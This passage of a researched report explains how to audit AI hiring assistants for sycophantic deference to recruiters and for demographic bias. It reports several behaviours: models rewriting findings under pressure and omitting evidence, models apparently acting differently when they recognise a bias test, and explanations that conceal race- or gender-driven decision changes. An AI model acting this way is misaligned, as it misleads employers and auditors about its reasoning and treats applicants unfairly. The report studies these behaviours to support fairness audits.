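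One demonstration used 100 invented candidates, five jobs and ten versions of each résumé to test a system that ranks candidates by text similarity. Changing the demographic signal had an acceptable effect by most measures, but results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for the ranking's quality. One of these borderline results concerned the neutral résumés, so an auditor who sees such a warning should check whether it also appears when nothing about the candidate's group has changed.

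### Telling agreement from preference

If the assistant ranks Daniel first after the recruiter praises him, it may be deferring to the recruiter, or it may have preferred Daniel anyway. The auditor can repeat the comparison without a remark, and again with the praise given to Nadia instead. An assistant that ranks Daniel first whichever candidate the recruiter praises probably prefers him regardless of the remark, whereas one that always ranks the praised candidate first is deferring.

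*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of reversal to general claims about work. It presented ten models with pairs of opposite statements in 12 languages and recorded how strongly they agreed, from −2 to +2. One pair consisted of the claim that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week, and the opposite claim. Llama 4 Maverick tended to agree with both. A researcher who had used only one of the statements would have concluded that the model preferred whichever week that statement described as better.

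The opposite pattern appeared when the statements concerned male and female managers. GPT-5.2's average ratings showed strong disagreement with the claim that men tend to be more effective (−2.00) and weaker disagreement with the claim about women (−0.98). Guey and colleagues describe results like the second as partial endorsement of women, but their overall averages add up only if both ratings indicate disagreement. Asking only about men would have made the model's preference for women look much stronger than it was.

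With scores, the auditor can put numbers on both tendencies. Let x be A's lead over B when the recruiter praises only A, and y be A's lead when the recruiter praises only B:

deference = (x − y) / 2

preference for A = (x + y) / 2

In the first example, praise raised A from 70 to 78 and B from 70 to 73. If praising one candidate doesn't change the other's score, x is 8 and y is −3, and the formulas give a deference of 5.5 and a preference for A of 2.5. But the candidates had equal scores when the recruiter made no remark, so the apparent preference arises entirely because the assistant gave more weight to praise of A. An audit that reverses the remark therefore still needs a version with no remark.

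BiasLab's statements were about groups in general, and nobody in the study was choosing between candidates. Applying its method to a recruiter's remarks is therefore only a proposal, but it would take little effort to try.

### Answer format, order and chance

The way an auditor asks for an assessment can affect the result as much as the remark does. In a separate part of their study, Roy and colleagues tested six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of requirements, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé that met the requirements and 14 variants that removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight models assessed each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

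The scores out of 100 responded most reliably to changes in qualifications, and the yes-or-no decisions responded least. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. But the model shortlisted every version in every yes-or-no test. An auditor who recorded only those decisions would have found no effect from removing the three required qualifications, and probably none from a recruiter's compliment either.

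The same figures can be used to roughly measure deference. Each missing requirement lowered the score by about 4 points in that example, so praise that added 8 points would make up for about two of them. The conversion is approximate because the models often gave different weights to different requirements for the same job.

Scores also mean different things in different models. The researchers found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 on the 100-point scale. A shift from 68 to 76 would cross the cut-off for two of the four models but not for the other two. The company should therefore test the format, model and cut-off it actually uses, and collect scores alongside the decisions if it can.

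All four models picked the stronger of two candidates significantly more often when that candidate's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked that candidate less than half the time. Rozado's models instead favoured whichever CV came first. An auditor therefore can't assume which position has the advantage and has to run every comparison in both orders. The remark's position in the prompt may matter too. If the remark always follows Daniel's résumé, the auditor can't tell whether its content or its position helped him.

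Testing a single pair of names can also be misleading. Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on identical résumés and found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with protected caste and tribal groups and other surnames. But when a résumé for an IT job lacked two requirements, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar", a protected-group surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav", also a protected-group surname, 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55. An auditor who had tested only one of these pairs could have reported a 23-point bias against the protected group or in its favor, depending on the pair.

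### Checking whether the reasons change

In their other experiment, Roy and colleagues found that models rewrote their findings when users pressed them to reverse a decision, so the audit needs to cover reasons as well as scores. For each requirement, the auditor asks the assistant whether the candidate meets it and which passage of the résumé supports the answer. The résumé is the same with and without the remark, so a compliment that adds no facts about the candidate should not change any of these findings.

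Some will change by accident, because models make mistakes without any pressure. In the checklist test, the share of missing qualifications that a model correctly reported as missing ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If MiniMax wrongly credited a candidate with a first-aid certificate after the recruiter praised him, it might well have done so anyway. The useful figure is the increase:

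change in false findings = share of false findings with the remark − share without it

The auditor should calculate this separately for men and women. If the recruiter's praise leads to false findings more often for men than for women, the assistant is also producing written records that favor men.

A checklist won't detect a comparison that is accurate but selective. To find what was left out, the auditor could list the main facts in each résumé beforehand and count how often each appears in the assistant's comparisons. If the assistant mentions Nadia's team of forty in 90% of comparisons when the recruiter makes no remark, but in only 50% after the recruiter praises Daniel, it is leaving out evidence to suit the recruiter, even if everything it writes is true. No study described so far has tried this method with recruiters' remarks.

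Reading thousands of comparisons would take a long time, so the auditor might have another model mark them. That model needs checking too. Guey and colleagues used one model to classify answers and a second to classify a sample of 600, and the two agreed on 96.3% of the sample. They also found that their scoring had wrongly recorded 4.92% of all responses as neutral because it mishandled some disagreements written in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French. The person or model marking the comparisons shouldn't know which ones followed a remark.

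### When the model recognises the test

A weakness of matched résumés is that an assistant given four copies of the same application under four names may treat the request as a bias test rather than ordinary work.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked to describe in their own words what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

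The researchers also made disguised sets, in which the four applications differed in quality. Across many sets, each racial group had the strongest application equally often and appeared equally often in each position in the list. The models said without being asked that the request was a bias test only 2% of the time. When given a multiple-choice question, they identified it as a bias test 70% of the time, but they did the same for 74% of sets that contained no racial comparison, so the question was probably suggesting the answer. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, also includes open and disguised versions because earlier work found that models behave differently when they detect an audit.

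For the crossed test, the auditor could place each version of a résumé in a separate pool of ordinary candidates, so that no request contains two copies. The remark should look like something a busy recruiter would type. A remark such as "I liked Daniel" could make a request look more like normal work or more like a test of sycophancy, so the auditor should afterwards ask the model about a sample of requests, in a separate session and without offering a list of answers.

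Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial difference that survived correction for the number of comparisons they made. Such a result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. To check this, they added known disparities to some of the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. The logistics company could run the same check by adding 5 points to A's praised scores in a copy of its results and seeing whether its analysis detects the increase. If it doesn't, a finding of no differential deference is little evidence that there is none.

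### What a pooled audit misses

An assistant can pass every comparison between groups and still reproduce each recruiter's preferences. Suppose a company has twenty recruiters, and each receives applications from 200 equally qualified people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Ten recruiters favour A and ten favour B, and the assistant's shortlists follow those preferences.

| Recruiters | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Impact ratio |
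|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who lean towards A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Ten who lean towards B | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.70 |
| All twenty | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is 1.00, although every recruiter's own ratio is 0.70. An annual audit of the kind New York City requires could report only the pooled figure. A woman who applied to a recruiter who prefers men would still be at a disadvantage, and the harm would be worse if the recruiters who prefer men filled the better-paid jobs.

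A matched-candidate test without remarks would also miss the problem, because this assistant has no preference of its own. A calculation of differential deference would miss it too if the assistant follows praise of A and praise of B equally. The deference shift itself would reveal the problem, because it would be large for both groups. Low differential deference is therefore reassuring only if the shifts are also small, or if the company has good reason to think its recruiters' preferences are fair.

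The company has to compare recruiters to find the pattern in its records. If gaps in shortlisting rates were due only to chance, a recruiter with 100 applicants from each group would usually have a gap within about 14 percentage points of zero. Here the gaps would cluster around 18 points in one direction or the other. If each recruiter had only 20 applicants from each group, an 18-point gap would be unremarkable for any one recruiter, but the spread across all twenty recruiters would usually still be wider than chance could explain. The company could then detect that its recruiters differ, but it would not have enough evidence to accuse any particular one.

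Recruiters also fill different jobs and receive different applicants, which could produce the same pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar problem in one of their own checks, where changing the wording of the instructions seemed to alter the gap between Black and White names by 0.32 points, but the names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

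### Auditing a system in use

Records of real cases can help separate the recruiter's influence from differences between applicants, if the company has kept enough of them. Along with each assessment, the company would need the model version, the order of events and the complete input, including the instructions, the recruiter's remarks and anything the assistant retrieved from memory. The final ranking alone doesn't show what the recruiter told the assistant. The procedures below are proposals, because the experiments above used test cases rather than recruiters' own conversations with an assistant.

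The most useful step would be to rerun the AI on old cases with the recruiter's remarks removed. Suppose twenty recruiters' original shortlists include 60% of the applicants from one group and 42% from the other, but the rerun shortlists include 51% of both. The applicants are the same, so the change must come from removing the remarks or from random variation between runs. To measure that variation, the auditor also needs to rerun each case several times with the remarks left in.

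Deciding which text to remove can be hard. The auditor can delete "I liked Daniel", but "Daniel explained how he cut picking errors by a third" is evidence, and deleting it would make the assessment worse. Two people could classify the remarks separately without knowing the candidate's group, then compare their answers. A remark may also have affected earlier steps, such as a summary that the assistant used later, in which case the auditor has to start again from the original transcript. If the vendor has since retired the model, it may be impossible to repeat the assessment exactly.

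An auditor could combine replay with the crossed test by running each real case four times, with and without the remark under each of two names, the candidate's own and one that suggests another group. This would test differential deference on the résumés and remarks the company receives. But real files contain many other signs of sex or race, and it would be difficult to change them all without altering the candidate's qualifications.

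Live records can also show how often recruiters praise each group, which no experiment with identical remarks can measure. Suppose praise adds 8 points for everybody, but recruiters praise 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Then

average gain for men = 0.30 × 8 = 2.4

average gain for women = 0.10 × 8 = 0.8

Men gain 1.6 points more on average, even though differential deference is zero. That gap could be fair if the men interviewed better, but if recruiters praised them because of shared hobbies, the assistant's scores reproduce the recruiters' bias.

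The number of cases an audit needs depends on what it measures. For one matched set of four scores, the auditor takes A's gain from the remark and subtracts B's. Suppose this figure varies between sets with a standard deviation of 15 points. A common rule gives the number of sets needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% level of significance:

number of sets ≈ 7.84 × (standard deviation / effect)²

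Detecting a differential deference of 5 points would take about 71 sets, and detecting one of 1 point would take about 1,764. Software can process that many, but an audit of yes-or-no decisions about real applicants needs far more data. If about half of the applicants make the shortlist, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups' shortlisting rates takes about 3,100 people in total, and detecting that a remark helps one group 5 percentage points more than the other takes about 12,500. Few employers have that many applicants for similar jobs, so most would have to rely on matched tests and use their live records to check that the tests are realistic.

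Choosing test cases carefully could reduce the number an audit needs. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question. In a case study with short biographies, the method needed fewer questions than ordinary sampling to estimate precisely how much a model's accuracy differed between men and women. Nobody seems to have adapted it to measure deference.

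Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. An employer can usually submit invented résumés through its own account, if the contract allows it, but may not be able to see the vendor's hidden instructions, switch off the assistant's memory or keep the same version of the model throughout a test. A vendor can do all of these things and can compare many employers. For example, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses a vendor's data to compare its matching model with several language models, drawing on real vacancies and the résumés of candidates who had declared their race or gender. The vendor was judging its own product against competitors, which is a good reason to let an outsider repeat the test.

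An outside researcher with an ordinary account could still run the crossed test, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Comparing recruiters would require the employer's records, and replaying cases would require help from both the employer and the vendor. Applicants' files contain personal data, so the company would also need a lawful basis for using them this way and have to limit who could read them.

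The results apply only to the system tested. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer generations. If a vendor replaces the model inside its hiring assistant, the differential deference measured last year may no longer be accurate in size or even direction. The company should keep its test cases so that it can rerun them before recruiters start using the new version.

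## What reduces deference and bias, and what does it cost?

The surest way to prevent a recruiter's remark, such as "I liked Daniel", from influencing an assessment is to have the assistant finish the assessment before it receives the remark. Measures that leave the remark or the candidate's name in the input, and rely on the model to handle it properly, have worked less well.

### Assessing before hearing the recruiter

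The logistics company would write its criteria before anyone read the applications. The assistant would score Nadia and Daniel against the criteria in a session that contained no opinion from the recruiter, and the company would store the result where nobody could change it. The recruiter would not add anything until then. If the assistant reassessed the candidates after each addition, the file might look like this, with invented scores.

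| What the assistant has received | Nadia | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria and both applications | 78 | 72 |
| Also the recruiter's account of how Daniel handled a chemical spill | 78 | 76 |
| Also "I liked Daniel" | 78 | 80 |

The full table shows that new evidence narrowed the gap and that an opinion given without evidence then put Daniel ahead. A colleague who read only the last row would learn only that Daniel was ahead.

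In the first row, the remark can't affect the evaluation because it isn't in the input. A recruiter's preference could still reach the assistant in other ways. An assistant with memory might retrieve it from an earlier search, so the company would have to switch memory off for this step. Interview notes may consist mostly of impressions, as they did at the firms Rivera studied. And if the recruiter had already met Daniel, the criteria might already favor him.

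Nobody seems to have tested this sequence with a recruiter's opinion. The closest experiment is in Christian and Mazor (2026), *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagreed about cleaning. Every request included both people's full accounts, and only the order of the accounts and the label "my side" changed. Both models tended to favour whichever side the user claimed.

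The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had read the same accounts under neutral labels such as "Person D". GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict in 79% of cases, and its sycophancy fell much more than under any instruction. Some sycophancy remained, as the model accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it suited the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, which may read too much into a seven-point gap. The gap is still a good reason to keep the blind assessment as a separate record that the assistant can't overwrite.

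The models were poor at setting up their own blind evaluations. They rarely consulted a fresh copy of themselves about a dispute unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. In a related test on race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its requests to the copy. The employer's software should therefore decide what goes into the first session.

Having a model finish its first assessment early doesn't stop it from deferring in later ones. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then consider a competing answer with reasons. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer 24% of the time when the competing answer came as a reply from the user, compared with 13% when it judged the two answers side by side. Six of the other models showed the same pattern, and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite.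 A flat "The answer should be C" with no reasons was far more persuasive, making the models abandon correct answers 76% of the time on average.

These models are old, and newer ones may defer less. But the result suggests an easy precaution. After the recruiter makes a case for Daniel, the company could put that case and the original assessment side by side in a new session, without saying which one came from the recruiter.

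The main drawback of this sequence is that the assistant learns what the recruiter knows only after it has ranked the candidates. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when the prompt displayed it. Some of the changes made when the answer was hidden were random variation. Even so, an assistant that can see its first ranking may keep it when the recruiter says "I liked Daniel", but also when the recruiter reports something important.

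If the recruiter adds a requirement late, such as a forklift licence, the company can start again in a new session. It can give the assistant late evidence about Daniel as a labelled report, and file an opinion with no evidence behind it without showing it to the assistant. A recruiter could keep restarting with adjusted criteria until Daniel won, so the company should keep every version of the criteria.

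### A second reviewer

A colleague could give another independent view by reading both applications and the interview answers without knowing whom the recruiter prefers, then writing down a choice before the two compare notes. The colleague has to work from the original material because the assistant's final comparison may already reflect the recruiter's remark. A second copy of the assistant would be cheaper but would share the first copy's biases.

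A human colleague may share the recruiter's biases too. At the firms Rivera studied, a second evaluator would often have looked for the same kind of fit. Withholding the recruiter's opinion prevents the second evaluator from copying it, but not from making the same mistake independently.

At twenty minutes a file, a second reading of 300 finalists would take 100 hours. To save time, the company could request one only when the ranking changed after the recruiter's remark, but it would miss cases where the model and the recruiter had favoured the same person from the start.

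### Removing the name

Employers often try to prevent bias by telling a model to ignore gender or by hiding candidates' names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested both. The researchers converted 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, with the surname Sato. Five models scored every version for a senior role and a junior one, such as finance manager and secretary. Using three kinds of prompt brought the total to 43,200 requests.

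When the prompt included the name and no special instruction, women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The gap was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five tested. The second prompt told the models to disregard name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap was then 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the instruction may have had a small effect, but women's lead was now significant in all five models. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

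For the third prompt, a filter replaced each name with a placeholder, and the gap almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so removing it made the prompts identical and any remaining gap was noise. The result confirms that names caused the gap in this experiment, but it can't show how the models would treat a résumé that revealed the candidate's sex in some other way.

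The placeholder also made GPT-4o refuse to assess 42% of the résumés that contained it. An employer that didn't notice could lose those applicants. A plainer label might avoid this, since Rozado used "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and reported no refusals.

Telling a model to ignore information can also have side effects. Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans and promotions, and compared its answers with its "blind" answers, given when the prompt omitted race and gender. Telling it to ignore race and gender reduced the average differences between groups, but increased the distance between individual answers and the blind ones from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale. Asking what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race and gender increased that distance to 9.24. An audit that compared only group averages could therefore record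 an improvement even though many individual decisions had moved further from the blind answers.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* shows that a model can still infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender after an employer removes names from résumés. The researchers created 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate's gender and membership in one of four ethnic groups. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. The languages revealed nothing about gender, but the other details together raised the model's score for identifying it from 0.47 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

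These clues also affected outcomes. When the 18 models compared each altered résumé with the plain one, the success rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about seven percentage points on average. Chinese men usually did best and Indian candidates worst. Asking the models for a short explanation didn't reliably narrow the gap, which rose slightly on average. The researchers deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so ordinary résumés may produce smaller effects.

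An employer could also delete hobbies and languages, but it would lose some evidence. Membership in a robotics club may suggest technical interest, and a second language might help someone who manages a warehouse team. These deletions would not reduce deference, because a recruiter's comment that "I liked Candidate B" can influence a model as easily as "I liked Daniel".

### Editing the model's internal representations

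Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to stop models from using race and gender even when the text revealed them. They first showed that ordinary safeguards fail easily. They asked models to decide whether to interview candidates based on real IT résumés, to which they added names that suggested different groups. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt gave little other context, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less.

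The researchers then added details an employer might include. With Meta's name, location and description of its culture in the prompt, Mistral Small selected Black candidates for interview 11 percentage points more often than White candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they answered only yes or no. Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back. The models also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference.

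The models' explanations gave no sign of this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

To edit the models, Karvonen and Marks used the fact that a model represents each fragment of text internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about men and for texts about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, which tracks gender. If v is the list for a new fragment and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, the edited list is

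v′ = v − ((v · u) − b) u

For example, if texts about men average 7 along this direction and texts about women average 3, the edit sets every text to 5 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers did the same for race and repeated the edit at every layer of the model.

In four open-weight models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by half a point or less for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make such an edit, so an employer that rents a commercial model would have to ask the developer to make it.

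Warnings also proved unreliable in the Japanese experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated the editing on newer models, and related work suggests it may be harder than it looks. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found concepts of race and ethnicity spread across many internal units, and concluded that developers would have to locate them separately in each model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified internal signals of expertise that influenced hiring decisions. These signals differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not, so equal hiring rates in one test may not hold under another prompt.

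An edit also covers only the characteristics its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues found that alignment had shifted models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, while shifting race and gender the other way. An edit that neutralises only race and gender would presumably leave the disability penalty in place.

### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also train a model to keep its answer under pressure, but it may then fail to change its answer when given good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in four small open models. After a model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a reference note. Before any extra training, the models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 17% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

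Training models to resist pressure made them give way less often in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a mistake when given good evidence. In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave way 33 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes from a reference note 54 points less often. Qwen3, the most resistant model before training, gave way more often afterwards on all four question sets.

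The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time. Both abilities improved in only 9 of the 16 combinations. They also found that many of the same components inside the models drove both behaviours. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that switching off weights behind sycophancy also made models learn less from experts.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used a more detailed reward that scored a model separately for resisting pressure, following the evidence in the prompt, staying consistent, avoiding needless agreement and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a kind of pressure that the training hadn't included, so the models had learned more than how to resist familiar phrases.

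Prompts and internal edits are alternatives to retraining. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) report that instructions tailored to a model's particular weaknesses reduced open sycophancy but left subtler forms, which they then suppressed by adjusting the model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues think developers should start much earlier, by choosing different data for pre-training and fine-tuning, because sycophancy is largely in place by the end of those stages. Changing that data would cost far more than correcting the model at the end.

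None of these experiments involved hiring, so an employer would still have to audit such a model with both bare praise and real evidence.

### Allowing exceptions openly

Employers sometimes have good reasons to depart from their own criteria, and permission rules let authorised people do so. Roy and colleagues also recommend recording findings separately from waivers. Daniel's file might read, "First-aid certificate: not met. Waived by the operations director, provided he completes the course before his first night shift."

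Separate records would let the company count its exceptions. If the director waived requirements for eight men and one woman in a year, from similar numbers of applicants, that would be worth investigating even if the assistant scored everyone fairly. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who often overruled a job test made worse hires, which is another reason to review exceptions. Requesting a waiver would add some delay and paperwork, which may tempt recruiters to rewrite a criterion instead.

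### Should a hiring model resist its user?

A serious objection to making a hiring model harder to influence is that it might also resist legitimate instructions. The employer is responsible for the decision, and the law requires some exceptions, such as accommodations for disabled applicants. A model trained to hold its position might treat a request to disregard a disabled applicant's low score on a timed game as pressure and keep the score.

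The position it held might also be biased. The models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly favoured women and Black candidates and marked down disabled ones. Biases vary from recruiter to recruiter, but a model's bias can recur at every employer that uses it. Trying to suppress deference can also create a new bias. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it began to side against the user.

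The best reply is to make the assessment independent and leave the decision to people. The assistant can report that Daniel lacks the certificate, and a person with the authority can waive the requirement or choose him anyway, under their own name. The recruiter loses only the ability to make the analysis agree with them. The employer can still accommodate a disabled applicant by changing the form of assessment before the assistant begins.

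This addresses concerns about exceptions better than concerns about bias. People can overrule a biased assessment, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed it. An employer therefore has to test the assistant for bias before making it more resistant to recruiters' opinions. If it marks down applicants who mention a disability, that change could leave them worse off, because a recruiter's praise may have been one of the few things that raised their scores.
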